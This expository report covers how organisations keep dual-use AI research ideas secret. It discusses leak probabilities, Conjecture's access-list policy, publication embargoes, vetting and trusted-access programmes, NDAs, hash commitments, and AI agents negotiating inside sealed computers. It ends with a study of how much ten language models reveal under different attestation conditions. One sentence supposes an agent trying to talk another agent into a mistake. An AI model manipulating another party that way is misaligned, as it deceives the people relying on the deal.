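If 100 people are each 99.5% reliable, the chance that at least one of them leaks is about 39%. Wasil and colleagues give 60%, which is roughly the chance that nobody leaks (0.995^100 ≈ 0.606).

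The individual percentages are illustrative and do not specify a time period. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping a secret for one year, a group of 30 has a 74% chance of keeping it for one year and a 22% chance of keeping it for five.

The calculation also assumes that people behave independently. Colleagues share an office, a messaging system and habits, so their lapses tend to be correlated. Suppose a company is equally likely to have a careful culture, where each person is 99.9% reliable, or a careless one, where each is 90.1% reliable. Average reliability is still 95%, but the chance that all 30 people keep the secret rises from 21% to 51%.

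Differences between individuals have the opposite effect. If 28 people are 99% reliable and two are only 39% reliable, the average is again 95%, but the chance that nobody leaks falls to 11%. Leaving those two off the list would raise it to 75%, so choosing reliable people can matter far more than shortening the list.

If 30 people are each 99% likely to keep a secret, the chance that nobody leaks is between 70%, if no two people would ever both leak, and 99%, if they would all leak together or not at all. Conjecture's estimate of 74%, which assumes that people leak independently, is close to the bottom of that range. At 95% each, the range is zero to 95%, so the 21% estimate is little more than a guess.

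Under the same assumptions, dividing staff into separate projects can make each secret much less likely to leak. For example, an organisation might have 30 researchers in ten teams of three, each team with its own secret, and a coordinator who knows all ten. Each person has a 1% chance of leaking, and anyone who leaks gives away everything they know. If all 31 people knew every secret, each secret would have about a 27% chance of getting out. With separate teams, only four people know each secret, and the chance falls to about 4%.

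However, the chance that someone in the company leaks something is still 27%, because the same 31 people are keeping secrets. Separation reduces how much each leak exposes, except for a leak by the coordinator, which has a 1% chance of happening and would expose all ten projects.

### Objections and replies

One early reader of the policy thought it would be slow, because a coordinator with power over every project but little daily contact with any of them could hold up work for weeks just by being busy. The reader proposed that the coordinator answer questions about sharing a private project the same day, add someone to a secret project within two days, and give an opinion on changing a level within five working days. Outside advisers would promise to vote within a month. These deadlines would be easy improvements, and the published policy contains none. The company's remark that delay is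 intentional answers the objection only in part, because a fixed wait gives people time to think but a wait of unknown length mostly discourages them from asking.

If everyone who knows a secret must consent to its release, it becomes harder to release as more people learn it. This is a smaller version of the veto problem between organisations. If each person independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to release a harmless project, a list of five will agree unanimously 59% of the time and a list of 20 only 12% of the time. Real colleagues talk and persuade one another, so they would agree more often than this. Each additional person who knows a secret also makes it more likely to leak, so the rule makes release hardest for the ideas that are most likely to have leaked already.

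The reader who proposed the deadlines also disliked unanimity, and suggested letting one person decide or letting a fixed number of members block a decision. Neither change would help with a project that everyone has forgotten. The policy includes a quarterly check that access lists are up to date, but its restrictions have no end date. Since most ideas that look important at first turn out not to be, it would be better if restrictions lapsed unless somebody renewed them. A restriction could also end when another team publishes the same finding, as in responsive release.

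Critics of the company made a more serious complaint, about power, in 2023. They argued that staff who did not know what most of the projects were, or even that they existed, could not tell whether their employer was adding to the risks it meant to reduce. Only the chief executive knew about all of the work, and the chief executive or a majority of the owners could abandon the policy. The company rejected the critique as a whole and declined to answer it point by point.

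One early reader suggested that a second person should know everything, mainly so that the coordinator would have someone to discuss strategy with. In the example of the ten teams, that would raise the chance of losing all ten secrets at once from 1% to about 2%. The added risk seems worth taking to have someone who can contradict the coordinator.

Secrecy also limits what outsiders can check. Conjecture later began a research programme called cognitive emulation, which aimed to build AI systems that reason in humanlike steps, and withheld details under the policy. The same critics said they could not judge whether the plan was feasible and recommended that Conjecture show it to a few trusted researchers.

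The company itself raised the concern that secrecy could strain its staff. Many were young and had moved to Britain from abroad, so they socialised mostly with colleagues and talked a lot about work. In its notes, the company wrote that keeping secrets is hard, that staff should accept this, and that by default it should not employ people who struggle with it. The notes also contain a different response, that stressed or lonely people are more likely to leak, so their welfare is a security matter. The company considered not putting anyone solely on secret projects, and giving teams a confidant who would know a project's outlines but none of its technical details, but it did not promise to do either.

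The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, decided in 2018 to keep its research undisclosed by default. It argued that researchers can think more freely when they do not have to ask whether each new idea should be made public. This is plausible in the first weeks of an idea, when there is little to check, but becomes less so as the work goes on and an unnoticed mistake does more harm.

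Conjecture recognised this drawback too, describing nearly all ideas as "brain food", valuable mainly because they set other people thinking. On that view, keeping every possible capability idea secret gives up most of the benefit of many harmless ideas to contain a few dangerous ones.

### Whether the policy is still in use

The policy is almost certainly no longer in use. Leahy announced in March 2026 that Conjecture was winding down, and moved to ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI. The company's website still has the July 2022 version of the policy, although the company had planned to review it every quarter. By 2023, according to the company, many others had praised the policy in conversation, but none had publicly committed to anything similar.

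The policy does not cover what happens when a company closes. Former employees still know the secrets, and their non-disclosure agreements may still bind them, but nobody can dismiss them for leaking them. Nobody is responsible for updating the lists, and a member who wants to release a harmless idea may have no coordinator to ask. An organisation that adopts similar rules should name an outside successor to the coordinator or set a date on which its restrictions end.

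### Publication controls at larger laboratories

Conjecture's lists control who inside the company learns an idea. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo applies much later, when researchers have a paper to publish. The *Financial Times* based its April 2025 report on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind researchers now need several approvals before publishing, according to Investing.com's summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

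DeepMind blocks some papers altogether. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says these include papers that contain sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, or compare it unfavourably with competitors. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company has also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily attributes such decisions to a wish not to seem hostile, a motive unrelated to preventing harm.

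DeepMind replied that it is committed to advancing AI research while balancing this against its strategic and competitive interests. It acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shares a great deal of research. The company and its critics agree that the rules are tighter but disagree about how much this matters. Some of the scientists told the *Financial Times* that they had left because of the rules, since being unable to publish harms a researcher's career. Former employees may be unusually dissatisfied, but they can also speak more freely.

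Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that under the new rules DeepMind would be less willing to release something like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. AlphaFold is a doubtful example, because Mora's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* describes the delays as applying to papers about generative AI.

An embargo has the advantage over Conjecture's rules that it ends without anyone having to agree, but it does little to protect an early-stage idea. By the time a paper exists, its authors, their managers and several reviewers all know the method, and many of their colleagues may too. A secret known to 100 people, each 99.5% reliable, has a 61% chance of staying secret. If 500 people in a large laboratory know it, each must be 99.9% reliable to give it the same chance.

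Anthropic has also described how it reviews releases. It treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish, weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and sends difficult cases to a formal review. Anthropic has published less detail than Conjecture did. Like DeepMind's embargo, the procedure covers what leaves the company, and outsiders cannot infer from it which employees may see an untested idea.

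### The worked case inside an organisation

The organisation with 30 staff could use most of Conjecture's procedure for the researcher's training method. The method would start as secret, and its access list might look like this:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Project name | A code word unrelated to training or generalisation |
| Know the whole method | The researcher, the project leader, one engineer who can run larger experiments, and the coordinator |
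| Know but do not work on it | Anyone the researcher told before joining |
| What members may tell colleagues | That they are working on a secret project |
| What alignment staff may do | Put questions to a model trained with the method, without seeing the training code |
| When to reconsider | When the larger experiments finish, or after three months if that is sooner |
| Who can release it | The coordinator and one named outsider |

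If each person has a 99% chance of keeping the method secret, the chance that nobody leaks it is 96% for four people and 74% for all 30. More people may have access than those listed, because whoever administers the organisation's computers can probably read the training code.

The entry for alignment staff uses Shevlane's distinction between tools and information. They can find out whether the model is more honest or only better at tests without learning how to train another one. They will still notice that a small model performs remarkably well, and from that alone they can infer that there is something to look for. The organisation might therefore give only two or three of them access at first.

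The last two entries differ from Conjecture's rules. Someone has to review the project again on a fixed date, and two people can release it without asking everyone who knows about it. If the gain disappears in larger models, they can publish the negative result so that other teams don't repeat the work.

The engineer's name is the hardest entry to fill in. Conjecture's procedure lets every member object to a candidate, but it does not test whether the candidate is competent, has a conflict of interest or can keep a secret.

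## Vetting the researchers who are let in

The organisation with the faster training method needs an engineer to test it on larger models. Suppose a colleague suggests someone who has run such experiments at a big AI company. Before sharing the idea, the organisation would want to know whether this person can use it well, needs it, will keep it to themselves, and can protect it from theft, and whom they work for. A single verdict of "trustworthy" isn't much help, because a brilliant engineer may be indiscreet, and a discreet one may keep the code on an unlocked laptop.

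### What the evidence can establish

Competence is the easiest of these to check because it leaves a public record. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), suggests looking at applicants' publications and conference appearances. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes some safeguards on the company's models for approved security professionals. It accepts professional certificates, public research or a redacted report of earlier work as evidence of a testing team's skill, but a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. Relying on public records undervalues people whose employers restrict publication, and accepting redacted reports partly makes up for that. A long list of papers is also weak evidence that someone can judge an untested idea, since even experienced reviewers do this badly.

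To check that an applicant needs access, NTI suggests reviewing grant documents and asking a colleague who knows the applicant's plans. Anthropic asks applicants for its highest tier what they cannot do with the tier below. Anthropic's question is better because almost anyone can describe a plausible project. But a candidate who has not heard an idea cannot explain why they need it, so the people already on the project have to explain it for them.

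An institutional email address or a business registration shows who currently employs a person, but not whether they do consulting work, own shares in a start-up or have a job offer from a rival. It is also out of date as soon as they change jobs. Asking researchers every year about their outside interests would reveal more, if they answered honestly.

Discretion is the hardest quality to observe, because keeping a secret leaves no record and people who leak are seldom caught. Suppose a careless person leaks one secret in five, and one leak in four is traced back to them. Their chance of being caught is 5% per secret, so after five secrets they still have a 77% chance of a clean record (0.95^5). A clean record is therefore weak evidence that someone is careful.

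Companies ask for specific measures against theft. Applicants for Anthropic's two higher tiers must attest that they use phishing-resistant logins, replace access keys at least every seven days, control their own devices and limit outbound network traffic, but an attestation is only the applicant's word. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes two controls that OpenAI applies to individuals: an identity check that ties a real person to an account, and a physical security key that keeps other people out of it. An honest researcher needs the key as much as anyone. Neither control protects an idea that the researcher has also written in a notebook.

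### Ability and temptation

The people best able to use an idea are often those with the strongest reason to exploit it. Testing a training method at scale, for example, requires a large cluster of chips and experience with large models. An engineer with both could also turn the method into a product, and has probably worked for a company that would pay for it. Someone with neither could read the same description but be unable to test the method or exploit it.

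Vetting schemes in biology and computer security are mostly designed to keep out terrorists and criminals, so they check that an applicant belongs to a real profession and has a legitimate purpose. A capability researcher at a rival lab would pass these checks. When an idea serves both capability and alignment research, much of the danger comes from respectable people doing their jobs. The organisation should therefore give more weight to what an applicant would gain by taking the idea elsewhere than to whether they are who they claim to be.

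### Comparing the methods

Relying on personal reputation takes the least effort and works best in a small field. Suppose a person could gain G by exploiting an idea, would lose L if colleagues found out, and has a probability p of being found out. Even a selfish person has reason not to exploit the idea if p × L is greater than G. In a small field, p is high because everyone hears about a betrayal, and L is high because the same few employers and funders control most of the jobs. Conjecture relied on reputation when it shared secrets with other organisations.

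As the field grows, colleagues become less likely to trace a betrayal to the researcher responsible, so p falls. In an example with assumed figures, a ruined reputation costs a researcher the equivalent of $500,000. The expected loss from a betrayal is then $450,000 if colleagues would trace nine in ten, but only $50,000 if they would trace one in ten. A valuable enough idea can be worth more than either sum, so reputation gives the most valuable ideas the least protection.

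Vetting by reputation also excludes capable newcomers, because people can vouch only for those they know. The lone researcher who discovered the training method would fail such a test because they have few contacts in the field.

Institutions can vouch for people on a larger scale. In *Know your scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a system for biological AI tools modelled on banks' identity checks. A researcher applies through a university or company, which confirms the person's identity, role and purpose. The tool's host keeps a list of trusted institutions, and an institution that vouches for someone who misuses the tool risks its reputation and its access.

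Under this proposal, independent researchers need an institution to sponsor them, and being refused counts as a further sign of risk, though an unknown person may be refused only for lack of contacts. Feldman and colleagues justify relying on institutions partly by arguing that most biological designs need laboratory work, which requires an affiliation or a formal collaboration. That argument is weaker for AI, where a person with a few chips can test many ideas at home. An institution may also profit from a commercially valuable method, so it is doubtful whether it can be trusted to guard one. NTI warns more generally that tests of legitimacy favour established, wealthy institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the global South. One of its interviewees wanted a human to assess applicants' information instead of an automated check.

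Contracts spell out duties and penalties. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* commits an organisation to approved uses, requires it to report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, and makes it liable for third parties' claims if someone uses its access in breach of the terms. OpenAI can also cut off a customer for breaking the agreement. The holder of an idea cannot cut off someone who already knows it, and would have to sue and prove that the other side took the idea rather than thinking of it independently.

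Background checks can expose a false CV or a criminal conviction. They are worth doing when the threat is fraud or espionage, but an engineer who later takes a method to a new employer is unlikely to have a criminal record. Checks also go out of date. OpenAI's biology terms therefore list background checks alongside periodic reviews of who has access and a named person who watches for insider threats.

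A trial period shows how somebody behaves, which no document can. The organisation could first hire the engineer for a harmless project that still requires discretion, and see whether details reach other people. It could also give the engineer a distinctive but worthless idea and watch for it elsewhere. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, suggest similar decoys for catching misuse of biological data. Trials are good at finding careless people, but a patient thief will behave well until given the real secret. Trials also take months. Discovering one afterwards is unpleasant, so an organisation should tell candidates that it runs them.

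For the engineer, a sensible combination would be a reference from someone who has worked with them on confidential material, a written declaration of outside interests, a contract and a short trial. A candidate without well-known referees could have a longer trial, so that no one is excluded for being unknown.

### What screening costs

Suppose 200 researchers apply for access to a restricted idea, two of them would misuse it, and screening rejects 80% of those who would misuse it and 15% of everyone else. On average, screening would reject about 30 honest researchers (15% of 198) and admit 0.4 who would misuse the idea. About 95% of the people rejected would be honest.

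If the two cases are independent, an average of 0.4 admitted means a 36% chance that at least one gets in. The table compares this with two alternatives. In the third row, applicants must pass two independent screenings. In the fourth, rejected applicants can appeal, and the appeal reinstates two-thirds of the honest ones and a tenth of the others.

| Procedure | Honest researchers turned away | Would-be misusers admitted, on average | Chance of admitting at least one |
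|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| One screening | 30 | 0.4 | 36% |
| Two screenings | 55 | 0.08 | 8% |
| One screening and an appeal | 10 | 0.56 | 48% |

The best choice depends on what the rejected researchers would have contributed. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue in *Position Paper* that overly cautious access rules can delay safety research when it matters most, before more dangerous systems arrive. If the 30 rejected researchers include the person who would have found the method's flaw, screening has made everyone less safe. An appeal seems a good choice for a moderately dangerous idea, and a second screening for a very dangerous one.

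The most important assumption is that only two applicants would misuse the idea. That may be reasonable for a pathogen, which few people want to release. But for a profitable training method, 20 applicants might misuse it, since misuse includes quietly using it at work. The same screening would then admit four of them on average, and the chance of admitting none would be about 1%.

Limiting the number of places can reduce the risk more than screening does. If the organisation chose four of the original 200 applicants at random without screening, the chance of including one of the two would be about 4%. Screening first would lower it to about 1%. A real organisation would choose the most capable candidates, though, and they may be more tempted than average.

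A short list also limits accidental leaks. One screening admits about 168 honest researchers. Even if each is 99% reliable, there is an 82% chance that at least one of them leaks an idea, which is a bigger danger than the would-be misusers the screening missed.

### Trusted-access programmes at AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish their criteria for deciding who gets their most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the company began in April 2026 with a small group of organisations that secure critical software. By October, its verification programme had three tiers.

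| Tier | Who can apply | What they must show | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity and a description of their security work | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access, for simulated attacks | Organisations | Testing expertise, stronger security and background checks | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access, for testing critical infrastructure | Organisations | Authority to test such systems, and work that the tier below does not allow | 25 | None |

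Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest tier. A small testing firm without the usual industry credentials can qualify for the middle tier if it has been registered for a year, offers its services publicly, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Even highly skilled individuals can qualify only for the lowest tier.

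OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, and also bars individuals from applying for the higher of its two tiers. OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely, and warns that buying a contract does not guarantee access. For its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's *Request access* applies the need-to-know rule to customers by requiring organisations to admit only people with a defined and approved need.

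OpenAI does not expect these checks to stop everyone, and *Request Daybreak Access* describes them as one measure used alongside safeguards on the models themselves. Honest applicants also have trouble with the checks. OpenAI tells people who fail identity verification that its support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. It also admits that it removed some individuals' access after its own technical error, then asked them to reapply with no guarantee of success. In a forum post, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user reports that they had had access since April, opened a new account on the advice of support staff, and were then refused despite completing the identity check.

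Publishing vetting criteria helps both honest and dishonest applicants prepare. When an organisation is vetting people for access to a single secret idea, detailed criteria may also reveal what the idea is about. The organisation could publish its general standards and complaints procedure while keeping the project's specific requirements private.

### Rules based on nationality

Eligibility for some programmes depends on the applicant's location. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes an academic plan open only to labs at American universities, and Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. After the US government lifted export controls on one of Anthropic's models, the company restored access for a set of American organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. These limits depend more on the institution's location than on the researcher's nationality, so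 a foreign researcher in an American lab may be eligible when an American working in Europe is not.

The programmes' published terms give no figures on how such limits affect recruitment or collaboration. NTI reports from interviews that international users and developers might find it difficult to join a platform run by the US government, and that some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves in case their research interests make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. These remarks give reasons a rule could put people off, but not the number it does. For a small AI organisation, the loss could be severe. Many of Conjecture's staff, for example, had moved to Britain from abroad, so a British-only rule would have excluded much of the team.

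Nationality is also a crude test. Suppose 80 of the 200 applicants in the example are foreign and the organisation rejects all of them. If foreigners are no more likely than anyone else to misuse the idea, the rule keeps out, on average, 0.8 of the two would-be misusers and about 79 honest researchers. Even if both would-be misusers were foreign, the rule would reject 78 honest researchers, compared with 30 for the screening.

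A foreign government can put pressure on its citizens abroad, for example through their relatives, so nationality is sometimes relevant. But an organisation worried about this can ask about funding, obligations and current ties, which relate more directly to the risk. Feldman and colleagues recommend official exclusion lists that name particular people and organisations, such as those under sanctions, and leaving other cases to judgement. An organisation may still have to follow a nationality rule that its government imposes, and governments also choose their own experts.

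### Tiered access to dangerous biological data

Biologists have a more developed proposal for matching checks to danger. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for data that could help AI models design dangerous viruses. Each level includes the safeguards of the one before. The companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, suggests which data belong at each level and how to control them.

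| Level | Data | Who qualifies | Added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users admitted through managed access | Access logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive or escape detection | Users with accredited identities | Physical security keys and hidden marks in the data |
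| 3 | What makes viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Users with approval for a particular use | Guarded servers |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Users screened in advance | Facial recognition and records of the data's origin |

Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool from a new Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics. Institutional or regional committees would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying experiments. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The companion paper recommends that the rules also cover privately funded work and that research funders not act as the judges. It gives the example of the US National Institutes of Health, whose committees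 can take months to decide on requests for genetic data and whose decisions are hard or impossible to appeal.

Some evidence suggests that controlling data would limit what AI models can do. Two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left certain viral data out of the training. But other models predict from genetic sequences alone how well viruses will thrive, so the levels may need to change.

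The controls would apply only to new data. In an article for NTI, Yassif argues that removing data already on the internet would probably be futile, and that most of the data that future models will need does not yet exist.

Emergencies are harder to handle. The *Science* article would let expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that scientists shared the first genome of the virus openly on 10 January 2020, and that vaccine developers were using such data before anyone knew how far the disease would spread. A panel would have had to grant an exception before it knew why one was needed. An AI organisation could face the same problem if a secret method turned out to reveal a flaw in systems already in use, so it should decide in advance who can approve urgent access.

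The comparison with biology fails once researchers have been admitted. Biological data can be kept on a guarded server, where approved researchers run their code and staff check the results before anything leaves. The host can also watch for unusual activity and withdraw access from anyone who breaks the rules. But researchers remember the ideas they read, so a mistake in vetting can't be undone.

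Research ideas are also harder to classify than biological data. A committee can sort data by virus family and the property measured, but it has to judge what a research idea would do before it can sort it by danger. Dangerous biological data is expensive to produce, so withholding it is more effective than withholding a method that others could discover on a workstation.

An organisation can still copy the deadlines, the appeals and the use of judges with no stake in the outcome. It can also adopt NTI's rule that people who use a tool through the developer's servers need weaker checks than people who receive the whole model. Under that rule, alignment staff who only query the model trained with the new method would need less vetting than the engineer. The engineer has to read the training code, so the organisation must finish vetting them before handing it over.

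## Letting someone judge an idea without being able to take it

Every reader learns the whole idea, however carefully an organisation vets them. The lone researcher with the faster training method has a harder problem, because they must persuade a stranger to take the method seriously before either has much reason to trust the other. Some tools let a reader learn something about an idea without being able to use it, or give the holder a claim if the reader uses it.

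### The disclosure paradox

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that buyers don't know what a piece of information is worth to them until they have it, and by then they have "in effect acquired it without cost". This problem, known as the disclosure paradox, applies equally to a reviewer or funder who would give credit or a grant in exchange for an idea.

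Suppose the training method is worth $1 million to a company. The researcher explains it and then asks for $600,000. The company gains $400,000 if it pays and $1 million if it uses the method without paying. If it cares only about money, it won't pay. A researcher who expects this will reveal nothing, although both sides would have gained from a sale.

The company could instead make an offer without seeing the method. Arrow expected such a buyer to base its offer on the average value of similar information in the past. In the earlier screening example, 20 of 1,000 ideas mattered. If each of those 20 were worth $1 million and the others nothing, a buyer who couldn't tell the ideas apart would offer at most $20,000 for any one of the 1,000. People who knew they had one of the 20 would refuse to sell, leaving mostly worthless ideas for sale.

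People do show each other ideas, because they want help or expect to deal with each other again. Arrow also noted that the original holder of information may be less able to exploit it than others. A researcher with only one workstation is in that position.

### What a nondisclosure agreement can do

A reader who signs a nondisclosure agreement promises not to pass on what they learn and to use it only for an agreed purpose. If they break the promise, the person who shared the idea can sue for damages or ask a court to order them to stop. Both sides must also state in the agreement what is confidential, which prevents some honest mistakes.

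Arrow thought legal protection for information could only be partial. Using information tends to reveal it, employees take it with them when they change jobs, and it is hard to define a piece of information precisely enough for a court to distinguish it from similar ones. The last problem is severe for a small change to a training procedure, because two teams could easily think of it separately, and a reader who copied it can claim to have thought of it independently.

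Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, add that the holder has to notice the misuse, gather evidence and go to court, which in principle means monitoring every possible use of the idea. A company that adopts a secret training method sells only the finished model, so outsiders may never notice. Even a holder who notices may have no reason to sue. If a lawsuit costs $400,000 and has a 30% chance of winning $1 million, the holder would lose $100,000 on average by suing. A reader who knows this has little to fear from breaking the agreement. If the idea is dangerous, any damages would be paid after the harm had been done.

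Many readers also refuse to sign. They would be accepting legal liability in return for an idea they know nothing about, a risk that Stephenson and colleagues compare to overpaying. The risk is greatest for someone already working on a similar problem, because if they later publish their own version, they may have to show that they did not take it from the idea they read. This problem is sometimes called taint, and it is why venture capital investors, who hear many similar proposals, commonly refuse to sign. The people best qualified to judge an idea are often working on a similar one, so an agreement tends to deter the most useful reviewers.

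Without a signed agreement, the conversation often never happens. Stephenson and colleagues cite a 2009 study of 1,600 start-ups, which found that many investment relationships never form because the founder may fear imitation.

### Timestamped commitments

A reader who worries about taint can protect themselves by proving what they knew before they read anything, and an inventor who worries about credit can use the same method. In 1676 the English scientist Robert Hooke published an anagram, *ceiiinosssttuv*, that established the date of his discovery without giving it away. Two years later he revealed that it spelled *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"), now known as Hooke's law of springs.

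Anagrams are unreliable because the same letters can form more than one sentence. When Galileo announced a discovery about Saturn in an anagram in 1610, the astronomer Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a message about moons of Mars. A dishonest author could choose the solution after learning the facts.

A modern timestamped commitment uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. One common function, SHA-256, produces a code of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, while changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code, or to work back from a code to the file. To commit to an idea, its holder takes these steps:

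1. Write the idea down, with the holder's name and enough detail for a later reader to recognise it.
2. Generate a long random string and add it to the file.
3. Compute the hash of the whole file.
4. Publish the hash somewhere with a date that other people trust, such as a newspaper or a public archive that the holder can't edit.
5. Keep an exact copy of the file. If even one character changes, it will no longer match the hash.
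6. When the time comes to claim credit, publish the file, including the random string. Anyone can then compute the hash and compare it with the earlier one.

The random string is necessary because a short idea is easy to guess. A rival who suspects what the idea is can hash likely versions of it and look for a match. If there were a billion plausible ways to phrase it, a computer testing ten million a second would finish in under two minutes. A 128-bit random string has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so even if the rival guessed the exact wording, trying every string at a trillion a second would take about 10^19 years.

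A matching hash proves that somebody had the exact text by the date the hash was published, but not that the idea works or that they thought of it independently. A person could overhear an idea and publish its hash the next morning. They could also publish hashes of 1,000 conflicting guesses and later reveal only the one that was right, so anyone relying on a hash as evidence of foresight should ask how many others the same person has published.

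Responsive release relies on commitments because they protect credit, but nobody can judge an idea from its hash. A commitment also doesn't stop someone who learns the idea another way from using it.

A commitment also depends on its hash function staying secure. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which should withstand quantum computers. One of those standards is built on hash functions, so the common hash functions are probably safe. Someone who wants a commitment to last for many years can publish codes from two different functions in case one fails.

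### Negotiation inside a sealed computer

Stephenson and colleagues propose a way for a buyer to examine the whole idea without keeping it if there is no sale. People can't forget on request, so AI agents examine it for them. The inventor and the buyer each send an agent into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that outsiders, including the machine's owner, should not be able to read. The inventor's agent explains the idea, and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the program releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the inventor at the same time. If either agent ends the negotiation, the program deletes everything.

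In the paper's model, an invention has a value ω between 0 and 1, which only the inventor knows. The inventor can reveal the whole invention or a part worth ω̂. Working alone, the inventor could earn a fraction α₀ of the invention's value. A buyer who pays P for what the inventor reveals gains ω̂ − P, while one who takes it without paying gains ω̂.

Without the sealed computer, the buyer does better by taking the idea than by paying any price above zero for it. An inventor who revealed part of the idea would then lose α₀ω̂, the amount they could have earned from that part. The inventor therefore reveals nothing and keeps α₀ω, and the buyer gets nothing.

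With the sealed computer, the buyer can't take the idea, so the agents can bargain over the extra value that a sale creates, ω − α₀ω. The model assumes they split it equally, so the inventor gets a share θ = (1 + α₀)/2 of the full value and the buyer gets the rest. The table shows the results for an invention worth $1 million whose inventor could earn 40% of that alone.

| Outcome | Inventor gets | Buyer gets |
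|---|---|---|
| The inventor reveals nothing | $400,000 | $0 |
| The inventor reveals everything and the buyer takes it | $0 | $1 million |
| The agents agree on a sale inside the sealed computer | $700,000 | $300,000 |

Real sealed environments have flaws that attackers sometimes exploit. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among several providers so that no single one can read it. In their example, any three of the five providers could reconstruct the idea if they conspired. They assume that three conspirators would have a 4.4% chance of being caught, and that each would then lose a business worth $7.5 billion. On those assumptions, conspiring doesn't pay if the idea is worth less than about $1 billion. For a more valuable idea, the inventor should reveal only part of it.

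Stephenson and colleagues call these assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and the limit is very sensitive to them. They assume that a conspiracy of three is much easier to detect than three separate breaches. Without that assumption, the same formula gives a limit of about $340 million, and with a single provider it gives about $38 million. The calculation also covers only providers with a business to lose, so it doesn't apply to a foreign intelligence service that broke into the machines and had no cloud-computing revenue at stake. An idea's price also doesn't measure its danger, since a method that sells for $10 million could do far more than $10 million of harm if it spread.

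The model also allows for agent errors, in which the buyer's agent sometimes offers too much or too little by accident. The seller's agent rejects any offer below the agreed share, and a budget limits how much the buyer's agent can overpay. When θ is 0.6 and the average invention is worth 0.5, the buyer expects a profit until errors reach 0.6 in either direction, compared with 0.4 without the budget limit.

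Stephenson and colleagues conclude that the scheme tolerates quite poor agents. Their result shows that the buyer needn't lose money, but half of all deals still fail, however small the errors, because half of the offers are slightly too low. If errors are small, the buyer can avoid most of these failures by telling its agent to offer a little extra. The model also treats errors as random, whereas a real agent might try to talk the other one into a mistake.

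A more basic assumption is that the buyer's agent can tell what an idea is worth after seeing it. The AI forecasters that Bansal and colleagues tested underestimated large gains, and an agent with that fault would offer too little for the rare ideas most worth buying. The agent could run experiments inside the sealed environment instead of relying on its judgement, but testing a training method at full scale would need a whole sealed cluster.

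The scheme protects an inventor from a buyer who won't pay, but it doesn't control what happens after a sale. A buyer could pay and then endanger the public by using the method recklessly. A researcher worried about danger would still have to vet the buyer first and include terms of use in the deal.

### A test with ten AI models

Agents can also fail to use the protection they have. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) first tried sealed negotiations in the board game Diplomacy, where players make secret pacts. AI players with access to a sealed environment formed fewer and weaker alliances than those without it. Bottazzi and Park suspected that the agents could not tell whether they were protected, and designed a simpler test.

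Bottazzi and Park had ten language models each play the inventor's agent for ten inventions. The model received a message from the buyer's agent requesting full technical details and had to decide how much to reveal. Bottazzi and Park gave the models four different descriptions of their surroundings and ran each combination five times, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored each reply from 0 (revealing nothing) to 1 (revealing every detail).

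In two of the four conditions, the model could check its surroundings with a tool that supposedly returned an attestation, a report from the hardware confirming which program is running. The table gives the average scores for all ten models and for three of them.

| Information the model received | All ten | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is not in a sealed environment, and messages may leak | 0.303 | 0.587 | 0.184 | 0.629 |
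| It is in a sealed environment, with no way to check | 0.445 | 0.894 | 0.237 | 0.750 |
| It is in a sealed environment, and the check passes | 0.468 | 0.926 | 0.640 | 0.219 |
| It is in a sealed environment, but the check fails | 0.091 | 0.437 | 0.091 | 0.009 |

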